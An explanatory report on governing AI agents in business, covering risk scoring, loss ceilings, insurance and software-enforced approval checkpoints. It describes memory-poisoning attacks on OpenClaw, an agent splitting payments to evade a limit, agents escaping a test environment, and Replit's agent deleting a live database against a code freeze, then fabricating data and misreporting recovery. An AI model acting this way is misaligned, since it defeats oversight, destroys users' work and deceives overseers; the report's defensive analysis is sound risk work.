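The changes of bank details need a human because they lose 25 times as much money as the refunds, even though the refunds are more common and produce 200 times as many errors.

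The cost of checking is also a reason to review changes of bank details rather than refunds. If a clerk costs $40 an hour, spending two minutes on each refund would take 333 hours and cost about $13,300, to prevent at most $2,000 of losses. Spending half an hour on each change of bank details would take 25 hours and cost $1,000. Even if the clerk caught only half of the errors, the retailer would avoid $25,000 of losses.

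This ranking would hold even if the assumed error rate were far off. Bank changes would cost the retailer less than the refunds only if the agent got fewer than one in 5,000 bank changes wrong.

The expected loss of $50,000 a month is an average, though. In most months the retailer will lose nothing, but about once every four months it will lose $200,000, which a small company might not survive. The method also works badly for harms with no agreed price, such as exposing a customer's medical history, because inventing a dollar figure makes a judgement look like a measurement.

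### How two companies assign levels

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, and the drug company MSD have described how they turn assessments into levels of autonomy. IMDA includes the two cases in its framework, but they are the companies' own accounts.

Dayos replaced its ServiceNow ticketing software with an agent built on Hero, a platform that Dayos sells. The replacement took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. The agent reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

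| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status queries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket without an engineer |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to integrations, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, but acts only after a qualified engineer approves |
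| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

For the automated 60%, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a selection of tickets biweekly. Dayos considers agents too immature to handle the top 10%, so it keeps the agent away from that work, though it may reconsider particular actions as safeguards improve. Dayos' press release *Singapore IMDA defines what qualifies as agentic AI* (2026) adds that access controls block unauthorised tool calls whatever the agent's reasoning. If so, the tiers don't depend on the agent remembering its instructions.

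The scheme is easy to apply, but some of its boundaries look doubtful. Dayos calls password resets fully reversible. The reset itself is, but an impostor who obtains one can read the mailbox before anyone notices, and that can't be undone. Asking the user to confirm does not help when the user is the impostor. Access requests are in the automated tier and permission changes are in the forbidden one, although granting someone access normally means changing their permissions. Dayos may have a good rule for telling these apart, but the case study does not include it, nor does it report the agent's error rate or what the audits found. Dayos also has a commercial reason to present its platform well.

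MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency based on factors that include their actions and permissions, the data and context they can reach, and how much human oversight they get. The level determines how an agent is approved. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick, light review, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the company's architecture review, with testing where appropriate. Before it enables agents at the highest levels, MSD is also installing software that enforces its policies while they run.

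MSD has a separate rule for agents built into other companies' software. By default, they may act only within that software. A vendor may have tested its agent thoroughly inside its own product without testing what happens when the agent acts in another company's.

Dayos sorts actions into tiers that determine what happens when a ticket arrives, while MSD assigns agents levels that determine how much scrutiny they get before anyone may use them. A large company probably needs both. If it considered only agency, it might approve an agent that drafts documents with too little scrutiny, even where a bad draft could do serious damage. MSD uses agents to help produce clinical trial protocols, and IMDA's account includes no results showing how well the levels handle such cases.

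The number of levels matters less than whether each one leads to different treatment. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, a web page accompanying a paper on agents in finance, proposes four levels, from "assistive" to "critical autonomous".

The retailer could let its agent look up orders freely and issue refunds unattended up to a modest limit, with a person auditing a sample. Changes to a supplier's bank details would wait for a clerk, who confirms the new account by calling the supplier on the number in the file. If the agent can change that number unattended, an attacker could persuade it to do so and then answer the clerk's call. The retailer therefore has to score the two actions together, even though correcting a phone number seems harmless by itself, and give the phone number the same protection as the bank account.

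### Averages that hide one bad factor

If a company scores IMDA's ten factors from 1 to 5 and takes the average, low scores can hide a serious risk. For example, an agent that permanently deletes files might score 5 for reversibility and 1 for everything else, which averages to only 1.4. The deleted files would still be unrecoverable, however simple the task or trustworthy the supplier. A better rule is to let the worst impact score set the minimum level of human involvement.

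Another problem is that sums and products of these scores have no defined meaning. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that such scores only put things in order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

Average error rates can mislead in a similar way. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* points out that small changes in wording or context can lead an agent to take quite different steps, so it may fail severely in particular situations even when its overall error rate looks acceptable. An agent that is 99.5% accurate overall might fail on most requests written in Portuguese.

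### Risk matrices that misrank

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of impact along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

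Part of the problem is range compression, Cox's term for giving very different risks the same rating. A matrix could easily rate the retailer's frequent, minor refund errors and its rare, severe bank errors both "medium", although one kind costs 25 times as much as the other.

A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks assessed under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the second leak ranks higher because each spill is larger. But the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

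Risk matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox showed that decisions based on them can then be worse than random. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains this with a four-cell grid in which frequency and severity always add up to a fixed number. For example, suppose both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the fixed number is 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.10 rates medium because one score is high and the other low, but its risk, the product of the two, is 0.065. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both rates low, yet its risk is about 0.14. Every hazard rated medium in this example is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

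Vatanpour and colleagues expect this relationship between frequency and severity in many real settings, because organisations work hardest to make the most serious hazards rare. The same probably applies to companies that deploy agents.

They then tested the concern on Canadian data for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, which met Cox's condition. The matrix did show range compression, with risks in the "low" category differing by a factor of 1,000. But every infection it rated medium carried a higher risk than those it rated low. Misranking appeared only when they added data points generated from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. They advise organisations to keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

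Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, makes the more practical argument that matrices keep a workshop on track and prompt discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. Neither reply refutes Cox's mathematics, but together they suggest a limited role for matrices. A matrix is good enough to separate status queries from releases to live systems, but it is a poor way to decide whether refunds or bank details are riskier. A company that can estimate volumes and costs should calculate the expected loss instead.

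### Error rates that nobody has measured

The weak point of the expected-loss calculation is the error rate. The 0.5% above is invented, and a company with a new agent often has little evidence for a better estimate. If the agent completes 100 test tasks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, the expected loss from changes of bank details would be $300,000 a month. To support a claim of 0.5% or less, the retailer would need about 600 tests without an error, which is as many changes of bank details as it makes in a year.

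A month without mistakes in live use also proves little. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would make all 50 changes correctly in about 78% of months.

Fraud makes the estimate even less reliable, because ordinary test cases don't include people who are trying to deceive the agent. An attacker who finds a message that works will send it again, and last month's error rate with honest suppliers is no guide to how often it will succeed.

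### Access that differs from the assessment

Even a careful score is wrong if the agent can reach things the assessors thought it could not. Suppose the retailer tests its agent on a copy of the supplier file, in an environment the assessors believe is isolated. If an engineer has mistakenly left that environment connected to the company's live email system, the agent can email real suppliers about changes that a tester made up. Telling the agent that this is only a test would not remove the connection.

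Under IMDA's factors, an agent in a sealed test environment gets the lowest score for access to external systems. The stray connection would make that score wrong for both impact and likelihood, and scoring the other factors carefully would not correct it.

A company should therefore test the limits that its score depends on. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. The retailer could set up a dummy supplier and try to change its bank details. A tester should do this directly with the agent's credentials, because if the tester asks the agent to make the change and it declines, the retailer still doesn't know whether the software would have blocked the change.

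## Deciding that the risk is too great

After a company has limited an agent's access and decided which actions need a person, it must accept the remaining risk (the residual risk), reduce it further or reject that use of the agent. IMDA warns that some risk will always remain and asks organisations to judge whether it is "tolerable", but gives no figure or method for deciding.

A company should set its own risk tolerance, meaning the amount and kind of loss it will accept, before anyone proposes a particular agent, because a team that has spent six months building one will tend to accept whatever risk remains.

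### Two agents with the same expected loss

Suppose a payroll company has $5 million in capital (what it owns minus what it owes). Clients send it their employees' wages, which it holds for a day or two before paying the employees. It is considering two agents. An expenses agent would reimburse travel costs, and the company expects it to make 1,000 errors a year at $50 each. A wage agent would pay the wages unattended. The company estimates a 1 in 200 chance each year that a fraudster tricks the wage agent into sending $10 million to the wrong accounts. If that happened, the company would have to repay its clients.

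Both agents have an expected loss of $50,000 a year:

- Expenses agent: 1,000 × $50 = $50,000
- Wage agent: 1/200 × $10,000,000 = $50,000

The expenses agent's losses hardly vary from year to year. If its errors are independent, even a bad year would cost only about $53,000. The wage agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of costing the company twice its capital, and otherwise costs nothing. Over ten years, the chance that it bankrupts the company is about 4.9% (1 − 0.995¹⁰).

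An average is a good guide only if the company can survive a bad year and earn the money back in good ones. If the wage agent saves $100,000 a year, it would need a century to cover a single $10 million loss, and the loss would bankrupt the company first. The average also doesn't show who bears the loss. The shareholders can lose only their $5 million, so their expected loss is $25,000 a year. The clients and their employees bear the rest, although they have no say in the decision.

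This is the argument for a severity limit, which caps the loss from any single cause, however unlikely that loss is. A use is then acceptable only if its worst credible loss is below the limit and its expected loss is smaller than its benefit.

The first test ignores probability because small probabilities are very hard to measure. Supporting an error rate of 0.5% required 600 error-free tests, and by the same arithmetic, supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000. The worst loss is easier to estimate because it depends largely on how much money the agent can move.

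Taken literally, though, a severity limit would stop the company from occupying a building that might burn down. Companies accept that risk because insurers have long records of fires and sell cover for them. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers find losses from autonomous AI hard to price because they have so little claims data.

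### Writing the tolerance down

To make "tolerable" usable, a company has to add a loss ceiling, a list of unacceptable outcomes and a named approver.

The company should base the ceiling on how much it could lose and still keep trading. Suppose the payroll company could lose $2 million and still have the $3 million it needs to keep trading. Other things may go wrong in the same year, so it might set the ceiling for agents at $1 million. The ceiling has to apply to the combined total of all losses with the same cause. A limit of $5,000 per payment does little good if one mistake can send out 2,000 wrong payments overnight, for a total of $10 million.

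The list of unacceptable outcomes is for harms that are hard to measure in money, such as exposing employees' medical records. Entries need to be specific, because one like "reputational damage" is too vague to check an agent against. Nobody can prove that an outcome will never happen, so the company can instead require that no agent hold permissions that would let it cause a listed outcome by itself. Uses that the law forbids don't need to be listed, since no one at the company has the authority to accept them.

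### Who may accept the risk

The head of payroll, who wants the wage agent, would get the credit for saving $100,000 a year. In 199 years out of 200, they would also appear to have been right about the risk. They probably supplied the 1 in 200 estimate too, so the person who wants an agent should not decide alone, even if they are honest.

The World Economic Forum recommends that the deployment's owner and a separate "accountable risk owner" both sign off on the design before implementation starts, and sign off again before the agent goes live. It also advises organisations to decide in advance what happens if the two cannot agree.

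PwC Singapore has a looser arrangement for an agent that drafts internal reports, according to IMDA. The use case's owner confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it, while a technology risk team helps assess it and advises on controls. IMDA does not say that the team can veto the use. Advice may well be enough for drafts that a specialist then reviews, but it would be a weak check on an agent that pays wages.

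IMDA makes leaders, from board members to department heads, responsible for defining which uses to permit. A sensible additional rule would be that nobody may accept a possible loss larger than their spending limit. A manager who can approve $50,000 of spending, for example, could not accept a possible loss of $1 million. Anything above the limit would go to the board, which would have to raise the limit openly and record why.

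Risk owners have their own bias toward caution, because colleagues blame them for losses but rarely for missed savings. Disagreements should therefore go to someone who is accountable for both, such as the chief executive.

### Choices short of refusal

The wage agent fails the test because it could lose $10 million and the ceiling is $1 million. The company can still change the proposal before refusing it.

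| Change | Effect on the wage agent | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a tool | It can no longer edit employees' bank details | It could still pay the wrong amounts |
| Cap the amount | It can send only a set total each day | Losses up to the cap until someone notices |
| Reduce it to drafting | It prepares the payment file and a person releases it | The person may release a bad file |
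| Delay | Each file waits a day, or the company postpones the use | Nobody may look during the wait, or the savings come later |
| Transfer the loss | An insurer or supplier agrees to pay | The insurer or supplier may refuse or be unable to pay |

The right cap depends on how quickly someone would notice a problem. If nobody checks the bank account over a four-day holiday, a cap of $250,000 a day allows a loss of $1 million, which is the ceiling. At that rate a $10 million payroll would take 40 days to pay, so the agent couldn't do its main job. The cap would work for late corrections, which are much smaller. The World Economic Forum suggests a separate cap on the agent's running costs, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up large charges for the model it uses.

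Limiting the agent to drafting keeps more of the benefit. Bank of Singapore's source-of-wealth agents, described earlier, work this way. IMDA reports that the bank wanted more consistent and complete analysis and less manual work. Most of the labour is reading documents such as dividend statements and drafting the memo, so the bank can save time while people still make the decisions.

A misread dividend statement therefore isn't enough to get a customer admitted. But if a draft omits a suspicious source of money, the reviewer may approve the memo because it looks complete. Much of the bank's residual risk now depends on its reviewers, and IMDA's account gives no figures on how often they correct the drafts.

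Postponing is useful if the company learns something in the meantime. The payroll company could have the agent draft payment files for six months while clerks prepare the real ones, then compare the two. Dayos has postponed its riskiest tier of IT tickets until safeguards improve.

### Where not to use OpenClaw

A company may bar an agent from some work and allow it for other work. For example, IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) advises companies not to use the open-source version of the assistant in mission-critical environments, which include core production systems, systems that must stay available and systems that handle sensitive data. It advises individuals not to use that version for financial transactions or sensitive personal data.

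OpenClaw began as a hobby project and came out in November 2025 without extensive security testing. By late April 2026, the database OpenCVE listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to it. More than 100 were high severity, and more than ten were critical, meaning a remote attacker might easily take full control without logging in. By mid-February, the security firm Koi had found 824 malicious "skills", or add-ons, on OpenClaw's public marketplace.

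These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because popular open-source software attracts many bug hunters and OpenClaw's developers have since fixed many of the flaws. The agent's broad access is a stronger reason for caution. By default, it can access every file that the person who installs it can, including stored passwords and keys. It may also take instructions from anyone in a shared chat channel.

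The agent also has a long-term memory, where an attacker can plant instructions over time. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants one instruction to gather financial data in one place when preparing reports, and another to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable, so a filter that checks them one at a time would probably pass both. The next time the agent prepares a financial report, it sends the data outside the company.

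For less critical work, IMDA suggests running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance, without administrator rights and with access only to the files it needs. The payroll company could let OpenClaw collect public news about tax changes on a spare laptop, but should keep it away from wage records even if it did well in tests.

IMDA adds that accepting the risk of broader access should be an "intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked default settings. An employee who installs OpenClaw on a work laptop has in effect accepted that risk for the company.

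### Guarantees for failed transactions

The last option in the table is to have someone else pay for the loss. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules that compensate users when an agent fails. If the job is to write a report, a third party holds the user's fee in escrow until an evaluator approves the work.

Escrow isn't enough if the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result. For those jobs, an underwriter estimates the chance of failure, quotes a premium and may require the agent's provider to put up collateral. In one example, a user wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars, and the underwriter asks for a 20-cent premium and $1 of collateral. If the agent fails in a way the agreement covers, the underwriter pays up to an agreed limit. If the user declines the premium or the provider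 refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a human signs to accept the full risk.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%. Even when the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged exactly the expected loss, it lost $1,412 overall. When it charged 10% more, it made $3,419. The rates were invented, and an underwriter with no margin will sometimes lose money by chance, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is. Still, the underwriter has the same problem as the payroll company, because money set aside to match the average does not cover an unlucky run of large losses.

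Higher premiums also drove users away. When the underwriter charged double the expected loss, the share of jobs with cover fell from 45% to 13%. The underwriter did worse when premiums were very low. When it recognised none of the real risk, it covered 82% of jobs and lost $67,483. A company that buys a guarantee should therefore ask whether the guarantor could pay if many agents failed at once.

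Transferring the risk can make sense even when it costs more than the expected loss. Suppose an insurer offers the payroll company $10 million of cover for $80,000 a year, and the company pays the first $250,000 of any loss. As long as the insurer pays the rest, the wage agent's worst loss falls from $10 million to $250,000, well under the ceiling, and the company still comes out $18,750 a year ahead by using the agent, after the premium and an expected $1,250 a year for its own share of losses.

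### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers are starting to sell cover specifically for agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a US policy for small and medium-sized businesses that covers their own losses and claims against them. Its triggers include an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays for duplicate and cancelled orders without human sign-off. The supplier then goes into liquidation, and the business can't recover all of the money.

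According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how Cowbell will handle claims. Given the policy's triggers, a company should probably keep a precise record of what it authorised. If it never required approval for a payment, it can't argue that the agent skipped that approval, and would have to rely on another trigger.

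Older policies are less certain to cover losses caused by an agent. According to Claims Journal, most cyber policies require a security event such as unauthorised access. But an agent can cause a loss using access that the company deliberately gave it. The insurer QBE says its cyber policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat that as a cyber event.

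Insurance coverage also depends on who holds the policy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) considers how insurance would respond to such an attack. The victim's cyber policy may well pay, but the policy of the company that ran the agent won't automatically cover the harm to others.

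Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional general liability exclusions from ISO, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers. Depending on the version, they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. An agent built on a language model probably falls within ISO's definition, which includes any trained model that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The exclusions would matter little to the payroll company's main risk, misdirected payments, because general liability policies don't normally cover them.

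The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for the use or development of AI from policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. In July it was still unclear how many insurers would adopt any of these exclusions. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that ISO's parent company, Verisk, is considering a separate exclusion for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer excludes AI.

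For now, most policies don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning neither expressly covered nor excluded. A company that counts on insurance to meet its loss ceiling should describe the agent's actual permissions to its insurer and get a written answer about coverage. The insurer may also ask whether a named human is accountable for each system and what the company has expressly forbidden it to do, as Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests.

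Insurance also neither prevents nor reverses the outcomes listed as unacceptable. A payout may fund the legal defence after medical records leak, but the records are still public.

### When the human process is worse

Refusing an agent leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance each year that a fraudster tricks the payroll company's clerks out of $10 million. If the company refused the wage agent, it would still face an expected loss of $100,000 a year, twice the agent's, and would give up the savings. Some employees might also turn to unapproved AI tools.

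This objection is right, so the severity limit has to apply to people too. A clerk who can release $10 million alone breaches the $1 million ceiling just as the agent does. Requiring a second person to release large files would help in both cases. The company should therefore compare a restricted agent with a human process that has proper checks, because comparing an unrestricted agent with tired clerks would only show which of two bad arrangements is better.

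A fair comparison gives the agent and the clerks the same cases, including unusual ones and attempted fraud, with the same information and checks. Someone has to establish the right answers independently, because if the clerks' decisions count as correct, the agent can never beat them. The comparison should also include the cost of each error and the time people spend supervising. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 payments at an average cost of $5,000, and the clerks make three at $1,000 each, the agent errs less often, but its errors cost an average of $5 per payment, compared with $3 for the clerks.

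The company couldn't learn from any realistic trial whether its chance of a $10 million loss is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 a year. That would take centuries of payroll records, and in the meantime the supplier would change the model and fraudsters would change their methods. For losses this rare, capping the amount that either the clerk or the agent can send is more dependable than comparing their records.

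Averages also hide whether errors happen together. Suppose the company has 20 offices, and a new fraudulent email has a 1% chance of fooling whoever handles payments in each one, at a cost of $500,000 per office fooled. The expected loss is $100,000 whether the offices use clerks or agents. If the clerks judge independently, the chance that the email fools three or more is about 1 in 1,000. If the offices use 20 copies of one agent that all respond the same way, the chance that it fools every copy, costing the company $10 million, is 1 in 100.

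Copies of a model can respond differently to the same email, and clerks who had the same training may fall for the same trick. A company can correct all its copies at once but has to retrain clerks one by one. However, the World Economic Forum warns that a weakness in one model can spread across all of an organisation's agents, and insurers worry that the same could happen across their customers. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* describes how one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. According to Claims Journal, parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for such events, which could leave companies without cover for the losses they are least able to bear.

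Using a different supplier's model in some offices may help, though models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. Either way, the payroll company should apply its $1 million ceiling to all 20 copies together, so that each copy can lose at most $50,000 before someone notices.

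## Choosing which actions wait for approval, and enforcing the wait

Even when a use of an agent passes the loss ceiling, its actions can carry very different risks. The invoice agent described earlier can check a warehouse record without approval, but it should wait for the clerk before paying $80,000. The company therefore has to choose its approval points, the places where the agent cannot continue until a person agrees. It also has to enforce the wait, because an agent that is only told to ask may go ahead without asking.

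### Four grounds for approval

IMDA suggests four grounds for requiring approval:

- **High stakes:** edits to sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and actions that could make the company liable
- **Irreversibility:** permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments
- **Unusual behaviour:** for example, opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
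- **Limits set by the user:** for example, a user may want to approve any purchase above a certain amount

Taken literally, the second ground would make the invoice agent wait for approval before every payment and supplier email. IMDA probably doesn't intend this, since its scale of human involvement includes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. A $40 payment is as hard to recall as a $40,000 one, so the company is deciding how much it is willing to lose irreversibly without human review when it sets that amount.

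### Rules that software can check

Software needs a fact to look up, a test to apply to that fact, and a result, so it can't apply an instruction such as "stop for odd invoices". The table lists a rule of this form for each ground, using the invoice agent as the example.

| Ground | What a manager might say | A rule software can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High stakes | "Be careful with supplier records" | Any change to a supplier's bank account or phone number waits |
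| Irreversibility | "Let me see the big payments" | Any payment over $5,000 waits |
| Unusual behaviour | "Watch for odd invoices" | An invoice waits if it is more than twice the supplier's median for the past year, or if the supplier has sent fewer than six |
| Limits set by the user | "I want to see the legal bills" | Any payment to a supplier on the finance manager's list waits |

The facts have to come from records that the agent can't change. If the agent itself labels each invoice "routine" or "unusual", it will probably label one it has misread "routine", and the payment will go out. The software should also calculate the median from bank statements rather than the ledger, because the invoice agent writes to the ledger.

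Small choices in a rule can decide whether it works. Suppose a dishonest supplier who normally bills $1,000 a month starts making each invoice 30% larger than the one before. If the median covers only the last three invoices, it rises with them, and no invoice is more than 1.69 times the median. The sixth inflated invoice, for $4,827, goes through without approval. If the median covers the past year, it is still $1,000 when the third inflated invoice arrives. That invoice is for $2,197, so it waits for the clerk.

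### Limits on the running total

A limit on single payments is easy to get around. If only payments of $5,000 or more need approval, five payments of $4,000 can move $20,000 without it. A fraudster might split an invoice this way, but so might an agent with no bad intent that is looking for another way to pay a supplier after the system holds its $20,000 payment.

The remedy is to limit the total as well. A new payment waits for approval if it would bring the total the agent has sent to that account without approval in the past seven days to more than $5,000. The first $4,000 payment then goes out, and the second waits because it would bring the total to $8,000.

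This rule has several traps:

- If the total resets every Monday, the agent can send $4,900 on Sunday and $4,900 the next morning. A rolling seven-day period prevents this.
- If the software counts by supplier name, one bank account listed under three names gets three limits. It should count by account number.
- If the software adds a payment to the total only once the bank confirms it, two payments proposed in the same second can both pass. It should add each payment as soon as it lets it through.
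- If each copy of the agent keeps its own total, five copies can send five times the limit. They need to share one total.

A fraudster with ten accounts could still collect nearly $5,000 through each, so the company also needs a limit on the total the agent sends to all accounts. It can set that limit slightly above what the agent pays on a busy day.

Running totals also delay legitimate payments. A supplier that sends a $1,200 invoice every day reaches the limit on the fifth day. The company can give that supplier a higher limit, which is safer than raising the limit for everyone. It can also leave human-approved payments out of the total, so one large invoice doesn't hold up small ones for the rest of the week.

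Some products already combine the two kinds of limit. According to *Trust Fabric Internals*, Gloo's documentation for its agent-control system, the software checks whether an agent has used up its monthly budget before letting an action proceed. For certain agents, it also applies an extra approval rule to financial actions estimated to cost more than $100. The $100 rule alone would miss a long series of $99 purchases, but the monthly budget would eventually stop them.

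### How SAFR checks an action

MAS's SAFR framework applies rules like these at a checkpoint, where each payment goes through five steps:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do in a "governance envelope", a structured record of the action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence.
2. The checkpoint matches the agent to an entry in a register of known agents. If it can't, it goes no further.
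3. It checks the agent's authority and retrieves the rules that apply from a "controls repository". Rajah & Tann Asia lists the sources of these rules as company policy, regulation, product rules and mandates from users.
4. A "disposition engine" applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: auto-execute, deny, escalate to a person, or observe, which means that the action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring.
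5. An audit log records the decision, whatever the outcome.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes the fourth step in more detail. The disposition engine takes account of whether anyone can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect customers, its regulatory sensitivity, and whether it is new or abnormal. These factors cover IMDA's first three grounds, and users' own limits come from their mandates. Some checks have definite answers, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, but others, such as whether the evidence is good enough, are often probabilistic.

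Suppose the invoice agent has a mandate to pay suppliers whose accounts are on file, with the seven-day limit of $5,000 per account. It proposes three payments in one week.

On Monday the agent proposes to pay $1,800 to a packaging supplier the company has used for three years. The agent is in the register, the supplier's account is on file, the purchase order matches, and the agent has sent nothing else to that account this week, so the checkpoint lets the payment go out.

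On Wednesday the same supplier sends an invoice for $4,600. It matches the order again and is below $5,000, but it would bring the week's total to $6,400, so the checkpoint escalates it. IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, and that approvers give a written justification for high-risk actions. The request might show the clerk the amount, Monday's payment and the rule that stopped this invoice. The clerk finds that the company ordered extra boxes for a sale and approves the payment.

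On Thursday an email arrives, apparently from another supplier, with a request for $900 and a new account number. The account is not on file, so the payment is outside the agent's mandate and the checkpoint denies it, even though the amount is small. Escalating it would be riskier, because the clerk could then pay a fraudster with one click. Before the new account can be paid, someone must add it to the supplier file, and that change has its own approval rule.

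None of the three payments gets the "observe" outcome. The company might use it for an invoice that is within every limit but arrives two weeks early. "Observe" flags a payment without holding it, so it suits only payments whose loss the company could recover or afford.

The checkpoint is only as reliable as the information it uses. As Boksic notes, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker's instructions could lead an agent to submit a false but internally consistent account of its steps. Boksic works for Treblle, which sells software that records traffic between systems, and argues for comparing the agent's account with an independent record. That advice suits Treblle's business, but it is sound. If the envelope contains a claim that the account number matches the supplier file, the checkpoint should verify the claim against the file.

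According to Fintech News Singapore, a company can install the checkpoint either by building agents that produce the envelope themselves or by putting a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their calls to other systems. A gateway depends less on the agent, but it may receive only the payment instruction and not the reason for it. Neither method works if the agent can reach the bank by another route. The simplest protection is for the checkpoint to hold the bank credentials, so that the agent cannot pay by itself.

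By October, MAS had released open-source software that implements SAFR so that companies could experiment with it (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*).

### An instruction that did not hold

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. After nine days of work on a database of business contacts, he told the agent to stop changing the code. The agent then deleted the live database. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent's instructions told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

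Lemkin also said that the agent fabricated reports and user data, and that it claimed recovery was impossible. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. The second account is more convincing because the OECD's entry dates from the first days of the incident and its summary is AI-generated.

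In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of what went wrong. IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model writes while it works may not faithfully explain its actions, and an apology written afterwards deserves no more trust.

The case shows that the agent had been instructed to ask but could still delete the database without asking. A model interprets a prompt along with everything else it has read. It may misunderstand the prompt, give it too little weight in a long session, or follow a later instruction that conflicts with it. A rule in the database software doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. If Lemkin's freeze had also removed the agent's permission to change the live database, the delete command would have returned an error.

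IMDA recommends system-level rules over instructions to the agent, especially for riskier actions. A company can block a tool or make it read-only. It can also build the order of steps into the workflow, so that the payment step becomes available only after the matching step has succeeded. IMDA adds that users tend to word their prompts differently, while a system rule applies to everyone in the same way.

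Replit's response also relied on changes to the system. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separating databases and making rollback safer among the company's fixes. If the agent works on a separate development copy, its mistakes don't reach the live data. Rollback makes a deletion easier to reverse but doesn't prevent it.

A system rule controls only the actions it covers. A rule that blocked changes to code but not commands to the database would have enforced Lemkin's "code freeze" and still allowed the deletion. A limit on the invoice agent's payment tool doesn't stop the agent from paying through the bank's website if it can open the site in a browser. The rules must also be stored where the agent can't edit them. Otherwise, a coding agent with permission to change any file might change the file that lists its own permissions.

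Prompts and model-based checks remain useful where nobody can write a precise rule. IMDA cites the detection of harmful content, which takes too many forms for a fixed list. The invoice company could have a second model read each invoice for signs of fraud. This model should be able to send more payments to the clerk, but not to release one that a fixed rule has stopped. Its mistakes would then add to the clerk's work without weakening the limits.

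### Refusal when nobody answers

An approval rule also needs to specify what happens when no approver responds. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if supervisors are unreachable, or if the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers.

The alternative is to let actions through when the approval system fails. This keeps the work moving, but an attacker could then get a payment through without approval by crashing the approval service, or by sending the clerk so many requests that some expired. If an ordinary fault took the service down on Friday evening, the agent could also spend the whole weekend making payments that were supposed to wait.

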